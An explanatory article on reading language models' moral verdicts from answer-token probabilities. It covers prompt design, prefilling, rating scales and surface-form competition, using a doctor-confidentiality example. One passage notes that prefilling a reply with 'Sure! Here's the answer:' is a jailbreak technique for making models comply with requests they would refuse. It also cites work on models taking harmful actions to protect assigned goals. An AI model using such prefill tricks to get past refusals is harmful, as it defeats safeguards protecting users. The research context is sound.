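# Reading a language model's moral verdicts from answer-token probabilities

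## What a token probability says about a moral verdict

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a given text continues. A researcher who wants to know how a model judges a moral case can read the answer it writes or look at the probabilities from which the answer comes. When a question allows only a few short answers, such as A or B, the model gives each of them a probability before it writes anything. Those probabilities can serve as a graded measure of its verdict. A probability of 0.95 for A looks like a firm judgment, and 0.55 looks like a close call. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have worked on this measure and disagree about what it shows.

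### From tokens to probabilities

Language models read and write in tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word; punctuation marks, digits and single letters can be tokens too. Given a text, the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its fixed vocabulary. A logit can be any positive or negative number, and a higher logit means a likelier next token. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give it in this form, where x<sub>k</sub> is the logit of token k, N is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and T is a setting known as temperature:

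$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{x_i/T}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive and keeps the tokens in the order of their logits. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. The temperature, T, stretches or shrinks the gaps between logits. If one token is four times as probable as another when T is 1, it is sixteen times as probable when T is 0.5 and twice as probable when T is 2. A user can therefore make the same model look more or less decided by changing the temperature. Keeling and Street argue that if any temperature is non-arbitrary, it is the one used in training, which is typically 1.

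To write, the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes a new set. A researcher can stop the process before the draw and read the probabilities. Programming interfaces return them as natural logarithms, called logprobs. OpenAI's *using logprobs*, a guide for programmers, shows how to use them to sort news articles into categories. Logarithms are convenient because the joint probability of a long text can be so small that a computer rounds it to zero, and adding logprobs avoids this. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 0.000014, and their logprobs add up to −11.2. Raising e to the power of a logprob gives the probability.

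The most useful way to compare two verdicts is by their log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Zero means an even split, 1.39 means four to one for the first verdict, and −1.39 means four to one against it. When T is 1, the log-odds between two single tokens equal the difference between their logits, because the softmax denominators cancel.

What a token probability estimates depends on how the model was trained. A base model has only been trained to predict text, so its probabilities estimate how documents like the prompt tend to continue. If a dilemma is laid out like an exam question, the model will give the kind of answer that follows exam questions. An instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow requests and answer questions, often with human ratings of its replies as the reward. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are language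 models rational?* that this second stage moves the probabilities away from those of the training text and toward whatever earns a higher rating. A probability of 0.8 in such a model is no longer an estimate of how often that token would come next in similar documents.

### A doctor, a patient and a partner

Any question with a short list of answers can be turned into a question about the next token. In an example from Stanford University teaching slides, the prompt stops just before naming the sentiment of "I like Jackie Chan", and the classifier compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. The same method works for a moral dilemma once its options have labels.

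Suppose a patient has a sexually transmissible infection, refuses to tell their partner, and forbids the doctor to do so. A prompt describes this case, asks what the doctor should do, and requests a single letter, either A (warn the partner) or B (keep the patient's confidence). An instruction-tuned model might then give the following probabilities for the next token, which are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

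| Next token | Probability | Logprob | What it begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.56 | −0.58 | the verdict "warn the partner" |
| " A" (with a leading space) | 0.08 | −2.53 | the same verdict |
| "B" | 0.14 | −1.97 | the verdict "keep the confidence" |
| " B" (with a leading space) | 0.02 | −3.91 | the same verdict |
| "I" | 0.12 | −2.12 | a hedge or refusal, such as "I cannot decide this" |
| all other tokens together | 0.08 | | anything else |

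The letter with a space before it is a different token from the letter without one. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, added the probabilities of such variants when they read moral choices from four families of models. Doing the same here gives 0.64 for warning the partner and 0.16 for keeping the confidence, a ratio of four to one, or log-odds of 1.39. The remaining 0.20 is the probability of replies that open with neither letter.

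### The quantity behind the token

A researcher usually wants to know how likely the model is to choose an action, however it words the choice. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, a survey of 28 models, defined this quantity and named it the action likelihood. Let x be the scenario, a an action, and c(a) the set of all replies that express a preference for that action. The action likelihood is the summed probability of every reply in the set:

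$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c(a)} p(s \mid x)$$

Each s is a whole reply. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. For the doctor's first option, the set contains "A", "(A)", "Warn the partner", "I would tell her, since her health is at stake" and many others. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible ten-token replies, so nobody can compute the sum. Scherrer and colleagues estimated it by having each model answer the same question several times, assigning each reply to an action by rule, and taking the share of valid replies that matched each action.

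The probability of a first token is also a sum over replies, but it covers all replies that begin with that token. It matches the action likelihood only as far as those replies overlap with the ones that favour the action. In the doctor's case, some replies that favour warning the partner begin with "I". If a third of the "I" replies went on to recommend a warning, they would add 0.04, and the action likelihood would be 0.68 instead of the 0.64 given by the answer tokens. The answer tokens can also overstate the action likelihood, since "A" is an English word. A reply that starts "A doctor must never break a confidence" counts toward the 0.56 but expresses the opposite verdict. A hedged opening does not show whether a reply goes on to give a verdict. Some models in the survey by Scherrer and colleagues opened with phrases like "As an AI assistant, I cannot make the decision for you", and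 only some of those replies then stated a preference.

How well the answer token represents a model's moral verdict depends largely on the prompt. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) told five models to respond with only the number of the option they judged morally worse, and the two permitted numbers took at least 0.98 of the probability on average in every model. When the prompt is an open sentence, evaluative words take a much smaller share. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) measures a judgment as the summed probability of 14 approving words ("acceptable", "justified", "right" and so on) minus that of 14 disapproving ones. With one sentence frame, the small model Llama-3.2-1B put only 2 to 16 percent of its next-token probability on evaluative words. Priming raised that share to between 31 and 63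 percent. Even a nearly complete share describes only the model's immediate answer. Wasson and colleagues measured the probabilities before any written reasoning, and a model that reasons first may give a different answer.

### Why researchers read probabilities at all

The most obvious reason to read the probabilities directly is that it takes less computation than sampling. One forward pass, a single run of the network over the prompt, gives the whole table of token probabilities, while sampling takes many replies to estimate them. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) used 60 replies per scenario for each of 22 models, combining three question forms, two orders of the options and ten repetitions. A readout needs no repetitions. Keeling and Street note that the frequencies of one-token answers converge on the token probabilities, so with enough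 draws the two methods agree on the first token. But convergence is slow. For a true probability of 0.64, the standard error is 0.15 after ten replies and 0.06 after sixty, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 2,300.

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, call the two approaches the logit view and the sampling view. Under the logit view, they subtract one answer token's logit from the other's and pass the difference d through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e<sup>−d</sup>), which gives the probability of one answer when only those two are considered. This requires neither repeated replies nor a second model to classify them, so it avoids the errors both introduce. However, it cannot detect when a model would reply without taking either side.

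Sampling works worst for rare verdicts. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that when an event is much rarer than one in n, the average over n samples is almost always zero, so it can't be used to distinguish a probability of 10<sup>−10</sup> from one of 10<sup>−20</sup>. Suppose a model would recommend some cruel option once in a thousand replies, which is often for a chatbot with millions of users. A sample of sixty replies will miss it 94% of the time, but the table of probabilities will list it at 0.001.

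Answer-token probabilities also show how strongly a model favours an answer, which a single sampled reply does not. A model that writes "A" may have given it a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. Shaw and colleagues used these probabilities to measure the effect of putting short, emotionally coloured stories with no moral bearing on the case before moral dilemmas. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the rule-following action by more than 30 percent on average, even in scenarios with an obviously better option. Smaller shifts can leave the most likely answer unchanged, so a single reply would not reveal them. This precision matters more as models come to favour one answer more strongly. Sauter and Schirmer found that newer models from most providers clearly lean toward the rule-following action in dilemmas where the models of 2023 were mostly near an even split.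 When a probability is close to 0 or 1, ten sampled replies will often all agree, so 0.97 and 0.999 look the same.

### A word, a preference or a belief

The 0.64 for warning the partner measures the chance that the model's reply opens with "A". Readers may also take it as the strength of the model's preference for warning the partner, or as its degree of belief that warning the partner is right, but both are inferences from that measurement. Practical guides often make such inferences without comment. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, for example, calls logprobs "a direct measure of the model's confidence".

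Wasson and colleagues write that treating a first-token probability as a preference "is an assumption", and they tested one consequence of it. Preferences should form an order, so someone who finds X worse than Y, and Y worse than Z, should find X worse than Z. They gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing, each pair setting two of seven moral principles against each other, and arranged the results in 60 sets of 21 comparisons. In 36 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking when any majority of the probability counted as a choice. When a choice had to reach 0.9, only 8 sets passed, 6 of them from GPT-5.2. Passing the test would not confirm the assumption, since a process with no moral content can also produce an orderly ranking. Wasson and colleagues therefore distinguish moral performance, which is giving suitable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because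 of the moral considerations at stake.

Jaipersaud and Creager got a much more consistent result from one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They gave each harm a severity score so that the difference between two scores predicts the log-odds of the model calling one harm worse than the other. The order of the scores matched the model's choice in 98 percent of pairs. The result may be more consistent partly because their harms range from a ten-minute delay to a hundred deaths, and partly because they averaged over ten versions of each prompt, with both orders of the options. Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately. When they instead averaged over orders and over vignettes of differing severity, four of their five models showed a consistent ranking, but for three of those four, that ranking appeared in none of the individual sets. A consistent ranking in averaged results is therefore weak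 evidence that the model had that preference on any particular occasion.

Token probabilities are also hard to read as beliefs, because beliefs are about propositions, not tokens. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking the model whether a proposition is true, adding up the probabilities of every way of assenting, and dividing by the total probability of assenting or dissenting. They take the result as the model's credence, or degree of belief, provided that the model has beliefs at all. They think a base model probably has none, since none of its training is aimed at truth, while a model further trained for truthfulness might. They also exclude models that have learned to lie.

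Keeling and Street reject that link between token probability and degree of belief. They argue that "probably" and "unsure" express real attitudes to a proposition and that leaving such words out is arbitrary, yet nobody knows how to combine a 70 percent probability of "Yes" and a 12 percent probability of "probably" into one number. Hofweber and colleagues leave them out deliberately, because they hold that a remark about one's own certainty is separate from the assent it accompanies. That reply is reasonable for "I am quite sure that p", where the assent is easy to separate, but less so for a bare "probably". It also doesn't address Keeling and Street's other objection, that two wordings of the same question can give different probabilities, while a degree of belief in one proposition should not depend on the researcher's choice of wording.

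Inferring belief from a token probability is even harder for moral questions. Hofweber and colleagues concede that training on human ratings may tie a model to what the raters believe and only indirectly to what is true. Raters are rarely wrong about the capital of France, but they disagree about whether a doctor may break a patient's confidence. A probability of 0.64 on that question could reflect how the raters split, or which answer they preferred to read, as easily as any view the model has about what the doctor ought to do.

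## Setting up the question so that the next token is the verdict

### Writing the prompt

To measure a model's verdict on the doctor's dilemma, a researcher writes a prompt with the case, a question, the permitted options and an instruction about the form of the answer. The case should include the facts the verdict depends on: the infection is transmissible, and the patient refuses to tell the partner and forbids the doctor to do so. It should leave out wording that favours one side, such as "innocent partner".

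The question can ask for a judgment about one action, such as "Is it morally permissible for the doctor to warn the partner?", or for a choice between two, such as "You are the doctor. Which do you do?" A model may answer that both actions are permissible and still strongly favour one when it has to choose, so a result about choices can't be treated as a result about judgments. Sauter and Schirmer ask for choices. They describe each situation in the second person and the actions in the first, as in "I refuse to kill the leader" and "I kill the leader" for a case about hostages.

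The options normally follow the question, and reversing that order can make a model less accurate. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examined multiple-choice testing in 15 models, mainly using MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Printing the options before the question lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 64 to 48 percent. A moral dilemma has no answer key, so a researcher could distort a model's verdicts in the same way without noticing.

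### Where the answer begins

Developers train instruction-tuned models on conversations with a fixed layout, the chat template, in which special tokens mark where the standing instructions, the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin and end. The researcher puts the dilemma in the user's turn, closes that turn, and adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so that the answer begins with the next token. Without this marker, the model may predict how the user's message continues, and the probabilities of "A" and "B" then have little to do with a reply. Base models have no chat template, so their prompts usually end with a cue such as "Answer:".

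The network computes next-token probabilities at every position in the prompt, but only those at the last token apply to the answer. It is easy to read the wrong position when software handles several prompts at once, because it pads the shorter ones with filler tokens to make the lengths equal. If the filler comes at the end, the last position holds a filler token instead of the last token of the prompt.

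A space at the end of the prompt causes a less obvious error. In the text "Answer: D", most models' tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) join the space to the letter and produce the token " D". A prompt that ends with "Answer:" therefore leads to " D". If the prompt ends with a space after the colon, the model has to produce "D" alone, after a token sequence that is rare in ordinary text. Published studies use both versions. On MMLU, *Mind the Gap* found higher accuracy in all 15 models when the space was part of the answer token. The gains were below 2.5 percentage points on MMLU but reached 11 on other tests. The choice also changed the top-scoring model on MMLU from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to Qwen 2.5 72B.

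Adding the probabilities of "A" and " A", as in the doctor's example, covers both spellings at one position. It doesn't fix a prompt that ends in a stray space, because the space has already changed the text the model predicts from. The Llama 3.1 tokenizer, however, splits a space and a digit into separate tokens, so both versions of the prompt gave identical results with number labels. With such a tokenizer, the space belongs in the prompt, because otherwise the next token is the space rather than the digit.

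### Supplying the start of the answer

Even at the right position, the next token may not be the verdict, because many models open with a phrase such as "I believe the answer is". *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B's most likely first token was a valid label for only 9.5 percent of MMLU questions. The researchers addressed this by writing the first words of the reply themselves, directly after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so that the model continued as if it had produced them. With the opening "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", the share of valid first tokens rose to 99.3 percent.

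The supplied opening also makes "A" less ambiguous, since the English article is unlikely after "my answer is:". But the method works better for some models and tasks than others. Phi-4-14B improved only from 10.7 to 41.2 percent on MMLU, and Mistral-Nemo-12B fell from 56.5 to 53.9 percent on questions about social situations. Some software also automatically closes the assistant's turn after the supplied words, so the model predicts what follows a finished reply.

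The same study included Moral Stories, a set of short narratives, each with a moral and an immoral action. The supplied opening raised accuracy on this set for seven of eight models but lowered it for Gemma-7B, from 77.5 to 64.3 percent. Asking for the format in the prompt, with "Please answer only with" and the list of options, raised accuracy for four models and lowered it for the other four, so an instruction alone is a weak way to control the first token.

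For moral dilemmas, supplying the first word of the reply can be enough to make the next token the verdict. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, gave 32 open models dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes. Each dilemma had two outcomes, Case 1 and Case 2, and the researchers started the reply with "Case". The tokens "1" and "2" together then had 0.984 of the probability on average.

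Supplying the opening can hide a refusal or a hedge, which may be the response that matters on a moral question. The method comes from attacks on safety training, in which an opening like "Sure! Here's the answer:" gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. In the doctor's case, replies beginning with "I" had a probability of 0.12. With the opening "Answer:", the model has to pick a side in those replies too. Suppose it now gives " A" 0.70 and " B" 0.25 (invented numbers again). The ratio has fallen from 4:1 to 2.8:1, but we can't tell from the two probabilities whether the hedged replies or the wording of the opening caused the change. Running the prompt without the opening as well at least shows how much hedging the opening suppressed.

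### Models that reason first

Reasoning models write a thinking block, enclosed in its own markers, before they answer. The first token of the reply is the opening marker, so "A" and "B" have probabilities close to zero at that position. Their ratio is still easy to compute, but it describes replies that start with the answer, which the model almost never gives.

The simplest solution is to switch reasoning off, as Sauter and Schirmer did in their main experiment. Some chat templates do this by supplying an empty thinking block. The alternative is to let the model finish its reasoning and read the probabilities where the final answer begins. That reading depends on the particular reasoning the model happened to write. To estimate the verdict on the question itself, the researcher samples m passages of reasoning, r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>m</sub>, and averages:

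$$p(A \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p(A \mid x, r_j)$$

Suppose that in the doctor's case the probability of A is 0.99 after seven of ten passages and 0.02 after the other three. The average is 0.70, although each reading is close to 0 or 1 and the model reaches opposite verdicts on different runs. Averaging also takes m runs instead of one.

It is uncertain how much moral verdicts change when a model reasons before answering. Sauter and Schirmer repeated their experiment with reasoning turned on for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B. The average probability of the rule-breaking action changed by 5.4 percentage points in one comparison and by at most 2.5 in the others. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so verdicts on individual dilemmas may have changed more.

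### Choosing an answer format

Option labels are one of several ways to get a short answer to the doctor's dilemma. The main formats differ in the reply the model must give and in their weaknesses.

| Format | Reply in the doctor's case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Option labels | "A" for "warn the partner" | Forces a choice; the label and its place can affect the answer |
| Yes or no | "Yes" to "Should the doctor warn the partner?" | Needs a question for each action; models may lean toward one of the words |
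| Evaluative words | "acceptable" after "Warning the partner is" | Much of the probability may go to words outside the list |
| Whole option texts | "Warn the partner" | Needs a score for each text; length and wording affect it |
| Rating digits | "4" on a scale from 0 to 5 | Depends on the layout of the scale; gives no direct choice |

A/B labels suit a dilemma with two exclusive actions because a single reading compares them directly, while yes/no questions suit a judgment about whether an action is permissible. Both actions can be permissible, so a model can consistently give "yes" a probability of 0.7 for warning the partner and 0.6 for keeping the confidence. An A/B question would not show whether the model judges both permissible.

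Scoring whole texts removes the need for the model to connect a letter with an option. The researcher appends each option to the prompt and adds up the logprobs of its tokens t<sub>1</sub> to t<sub>k</sub>:

$$\log p(\text{option} \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

Summing token log-probabilities penalises long options. Suppose "Warn the partner" has three tokens, the other option has five, and every token has a probability of 0.5. The first option then has a probability of 0.125 and the second 0.031, a fourfold difference due entirely to length. Dividing each sum by the number of tokens removes this difference, but the result is an average per token, not the log-probability of the option.

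### Reading a rating from its digits

A rating scale gives more than two possible answers, and the digit probabilities can be combined into a mean. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, use a scale from 0 to 5. Let p<sub>n</sub> be the probability of digit n after rescaling, so that the six digits sum to one. The mean rating and its variance are

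$$\mu = \sum_{n=0}^{5} n\,p_n, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sum_{n=0}^{5} (n-\mu)^2\,p_n$$

Suppose a model rates its agreement with "the doctor should warn the partner" from 0 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). It gives the digits from 0 to 5 the invented probabilities 0.02, 0.08, 0.10, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.15. The mean is 0.08 + 0.20 + 0.60 + 1.80 + 0.75 = 3.43, and the standard deviation is 1.21. A model that gave probability 0.314 to the digit 0 and 0.686 to the digit 5 would have the same mean but a standard deviation of 2.32. The mean alone therefore can't distinguish a model whose probability is split between the extremes from one that mildly agrees.

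Costa and colleagues measured how much role-play changes moral ratings. They told models to take on each of 100 personas and answer the 30 items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists use to measure concern for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each reply had to start with a digit, followed by the reasoning. From the ratings they computed moral robustness, which is one divided by the average standard deviation of repeated ratings by the same persona. They also computed moral susceptibility, which is the standard deviation, across personas, of the mean rating for an item, averaged over the items.

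They ranked 15 models by sampling ten replies for every persona and item, or 30,000 requests per model. At a temperature of 0.1, robustness ranged from about 3.3 for DeepSeek V3 and Grok 4 to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Susceptibility varied much less, from 0.66 to 1.04. A robustness of 108 corresponds to an average standard deviation of 0.009. If one of ten ratings differs from the rest by one point, the standard deviation is 0.32, so Claude's score would fit one such deviation in about 3 percent of the persona–item pairs and identical ratings in the rest. With so few deviations, ten samples per pair measure the spread only coarsely.

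Digit probabilities would measure that spread directly, but Costa and colleagues had them for only five OpenAI models. For those models, they could calculate robustness and susceptibility at any temperature from one reading per persona and item. Robustness fell quickly as temperature rose, while susceptibility changed more moderately. They checked the calculated curves for the smallest models by drawing 50 samples per persona and item at each of three temperatures, and the results agreed well. When the provider's list of likely tokens omitted a digit, they estimated its probability, but these estimates had almost no effect on overall robustness or susceptibility.

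The layout of a rating scale also needs testing. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2024) adapts a questionnaire about utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. The original instructions explain only points 1, 4 and 7 of a seven-point scale. The researchers found that different instructions significantly changed the models' answers, so they listed every permitted answer and averaged over six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed and some with words in place of numbers. They used sampled answers, but the same averaging works for digit probabilities.

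Averaging results from a scale and its reverse can cancel a preference for high numbers. Suppose a model's real mean on a seven-point scale is m, but it picks numbers that are b points too high. The ordinary scale gives m + b. The reversed scale gives 8 − m + b, and subtracting that from 8 gives m − b. The average of the two results is m. The correction is exact only if the preference has the same strength on both scales and the ends of the scale don't cut it off.

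### Averaging over question forms

A verdict that depends on one way of asking is weak evidence about the dilemma. Sauter and Schirmer therefore averaged over three question forms from the earlier survey by Scherrer and colleagues. The A/B form asks for the letter of the preferred action. The "compare" form asks whether the model prefers one action to the other, and the "repeat" form asks it to write out the action it prefers. If Z is the set of forms and z(x) is scenario x in form z, their measure, the marginal action likelihood, is

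$$p(a \mid Z(x)) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z} p(a \mid z(x))$$

If the likelihood of warning the partner in the doctor's case were 0.80 in the A/B form, 0.60 in the compare form and 0.70 in the repeat form, the marginal action likelihood would be 0.70. The separate values are also worth reporting, because 0.70 in every form would give the same marginal likelihood but be a much more stable result.

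The first token can't supply the value for the repeat form. In the hostage case, both actions begin with "I", and the verdict appears only in the next word, "refuse" or "kill". Sauter and Schirmer estimated all three values from sampled replies, and used the probabilities of "A" and "B" only in a separate experiment on changing a model's internal activity. When a model gave no valid reply to one form, they entered 0.5 for it, which treats a refusal as an even split. If the doctor's compare question produced only refusals, the average would be 0.67, and a reader could mistake the missing answer for moral uncertainty.

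The researchers studied how added context changes a verdict. They started with 302 dilemmas in which one action breaks a moral rule such as "Do not kill". GPT-4o wrote up to three variations of each dilemma, and the researchers reviewed them. In the hostage case, the only way to save the hostages is to kill the gang's leader. The consequentialist variation adds that his death could prevent further crimes, the emotional one adds the hostages' terrified screams, and the relational one replaces the hostages with "your family". The researchers also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people.

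The probability of breaking the rule rose for nearly all 22 models, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The table gives the average increase, in percentage points, separately for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and closed-weight models, which outsiders can use only through the provider's service.

| Added context | Open-weight models | Closed-weight models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
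| Consequentialist | 11.1 | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| Emotional | 5.8 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| Relational | 4.8 | 6.3 | 12.2 |

Stated consequences shifted the models' verdicts most, while personal ties shifted people's verdicts most. Models that began by strongly favouring the rule shifted about as much as the others. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas was also a poor predictor of whether context would change its verdicts in the same way as theirs. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B matched the human verdict in only 35 percent of the original cases, but its shifts followed the human ones comparatively well in two of the three variations. These comparisons are tentative because they rest on 20 dilemmas and a mostly young, European group of respondents.

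The variations also differ in length, which could explain part of the result. The original descriptions average 36 words, the relational ones 38, the consequentialist ones 46 and the emotional ones 49. The study has no control in which the extra words are morally irrelevant, and Shaw and colleagues had found that irrelevant stories can shift moral choices. Some of the larger shifts may therefore come from extra text near the decision. Averaging over question forms can't remove this effect, because all three forms contain the same description.

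### Checks before the main run

The researcher should run the tokenizer on the complete prompt with each permitted answer attached, and confirm that every label adds exactly one token. Checking the labels alone isn't enough, because a preceding space can change how the text splits. Scales that go up to 10 need particular care because some tokenizers split "10" into "1" and "0". The probability of "1" as the next token then includes every reply of "10", so replies of strongest agreement are counted as weakest.

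The next step is to print the most likely tokens at the reading position for a sample of dilemmas. The top token should belong to the answer set. If it doesn't, the token itself usually points to the cause. A space suggests a problem with the end of the prompt, a thinking marker means that reasoning is still on, and "I" suggests a hedge or an introductory phrase. If the top token is "A", letting the model write a few more words shows whether it is a verdict or the start of a sentence.

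The last check uses a case with an obvious answer. A doctor can sell a patient's test results to a newspaper or refuse, and a capable model should give nearly all the probability to refusing. The researcher swaps the two options, so the right answer moves from A to B. If the readout still favours A, the code may have mixed up the labels, or the model may be answering by letter or position. If refusing gets only 0.60 in both orders, the set-up is pulling even clear verdicts toward 0.5, and 0.64 on the doctor's dilemma is not evidence of a close call.

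## When one answer can be worded in several ways

A model can express disapproval of the doctor's silence by calling it "wrong", "immoral" or "unacceptable". These words express the same verdict, but they are different tokens, so the probability of that verdict is split among them. A researcher who reads only the probability of "wrong" will therefore underestimate the strength of the model's verdict. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave this effect its name.

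Surface-form competition can change which answer wins. *What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary language of three words. Asked "Who barks?", a model gives "dog" 0.3, "puppy" 0.3 and "cat" 0.4. If the permitted answers are "dog" and "cat", "cat" wins, although 0.6 of the probability is on words for a dog. Holtzman and colleagues report a real case in which GPT-3, asked for the most populous nation in North America, ranked "USA" above "Canada" but ranked "Canada" first when "USA" was written as "U.S. of A."

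Using option labels mostly avoids competition between wordings, because the prompt fixes one short wording for each verdict. The problem matters when the model completes a sentence in its own words, or when the researcher scores the full text of each option.

### Dividing by a neutral probability

The remedy that Holtzman and colleagues proposed starts from pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more likely an answer y becomes once the question x is there:

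$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y) = \log\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)} = \log\frac{P(x \mid y)}{P(x)}$$

The second form follows from Bayes' rule and shows why the measure might help. P(x) is the same for every option, so ranking the options by mutual information is the same as ranking them by P(x | y), the probability of the question given the answer. Every option is then scored on the same string, so the number of synonyms it has no longer matters. In the barking example, the three words have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 before the question. Dividing gives 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 for "dog" and 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 for "cat", so "dog" ranks above "cat".

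P(y) is hard to measure, because language models give erratic probabilities to a phrase without any context. Holtzman and colleagues replaced it with the answer's probability after a short neutral prompt, usually the last words of the full one. They used "because" for questions about causes and "? the answer is:" for a set of common-sense questions. The result is domain-conditional pointwise mutual information:

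$$\mathrm{PMI}_{DC}(x,y) = \log\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{neutral}})}$$

Suppose the doctor's case ends with "The doctor should", and the model continues with "tell her" with probability 0.02 and "say nothing" with probability 0.03 (these numbers are also invented). The raw probabilities favour silence. After "The doctor should" alone, without the case, the two phrases have probabilities of 0.005 and 0.015. Adding the case makes "tell her" four times as likely and "say nothing" only twice as likely, so the corrected ranking favours telling the partner.

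Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on 16 sets of questions with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes. The correction gave the best or joint best accuracy on 63 to 87 percent of the sets, depending on the model. For the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 33 to 58 percent. It lowered accuracy on the easier half of another science test from 74 to 63 percent.

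To show that competition was the cause, they reversed a test in which the model picks the more likely cause or effect of an event, so that the model scored one fixed sentence after each option. Raw probability, length-adjusted probability and the correction then all reached the same accuracy. This agreement was guaranteed, because a fixed sentence has the same length and the same neutral probability whichever option comes before it. Comparing raw probability before and after the reversal is more informative. Its accuracy rose in four of the eight models, fell in three and stayed the same in one. In the largest model, it fell from 85.2 to 83.6 percent, while the correction had reached 89.2 percent on the original test. The reversed sentences are less natural, which may have lowered accuracy somewhat, but competition probably explains only part of the correction's gain.

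The correction also doesn't account for synonyms. If the neutral prompt had given "dog", "puppy" and "cat" a third each, dividing by those probabilities would not have changed the ranking, and "cat" would still have won with 0.4, even though "dog" and "puppy" together had 0.6. The correction works only to the extent that an answer is at the same disadvantage under the neutral prompt as under the real one.

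With moral questions, "say nothing" may have a high neutral probability because it is a common phrase or because the model tends to recommend discretion. Dividing by the neutral probability removes both effects, but a general tendency toward discretion is part of what a researcher may want to measure. Rescaling the corrected scores of 4 and 2 to 0.67 and 0.33 would make them look like verdict probabilities, but they would only compare the factors by which the case raised each phrase's probability. The scores also depend heavily on very small numbers. If the neutral probability of "say nothing" were 0.0075 instead of 0.015, the two options would tie.

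### When competition cannot change the winner

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, asked how much competition there is in the first place. Let L be the set of permitted answers and G<sub>ℓ</sub> the set of all wordings equivalent to answer ℓ, including ℓ itself. The amount of competition is the probability of all the wordings that the researcher does not count:

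$$\mathrm{SFC}(L, x) = \sum_{\ell \in L}\big(P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x)\big)$$

Nobody can list every equivalent wording, so the sum is impossible to compute directly. It does have a ceiling, however. If M is the valid-answer mass, the total probability of the permitted answers, then competition can't exceed the remainder, 1 − M. This gives a simple test. Let p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> be the probabilities of the two leading answers. Competition cannot change the winner if

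$$1 - M < p_1 - p_2$$

In the doctor's A/B table, warning the partner has a probability of 0.64 and keeping the confidence has 0.16. The remainder, 0.20, is smaller than the gap, 0.48, so the condition holds. Even if every other reply meant keeping the confidence, that option would total only 0.36. With "tell her" at 0.02 and "say nothing" at 0.03, the remainder is 0.95 and the gap is 0.01, so a single uncounted synonym could reverse the result.

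The condition guarantees which answer wins, but not by how much. The ratio in the A/B table could be anywhere from 1.8:1 to 5.25:1, depending on how the remaining 0.20 divides between the two answers. The guarantee also depends on the counted tokens meaning what the researcher thinks they mean. The verdict would reverse if more than 0.14 of the 0.64 came from replies that use "A" as an article and go on to defend confidentiality, and all of the remaining 0.20 also favoured confidentiality.

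Wiegreffe and colleagues tested the condition on six models and three sets of exam-style questions. For davinci, the largest GPT-3 base model, it held on 0.5 percent of MMLU questions when the prompt contained only the question. With lettered options and one solved example, it held on 88 percent, and with eight examples, on 98 percent. Lettered options thus nearly eliminate the risk that competition between wordings changes which answer gets the highest probability, at least once the model has seen the format.

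More probability on the permitted answers did not always mean higher accuracy. Across prompt formats and numbers of examples, the correlation between valid-answer mass and accuracy on MMLU was about 1 for two instruction-tuned models, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, but −0.84 for two base models, curie and OPT 30B. Another experiment helps explain this. Showing the models the options without the question raised the average valid-answer mass from 0 to 67 percent. Adding the question raised the mass by only 3 more percentage points but raised accuracy by 12. A high valid-answer mass is therefore evidence that the model has recognised the format, and a total of 0.98 on "A" and "B" does not indicate that it has taken in the details of a dilemma.

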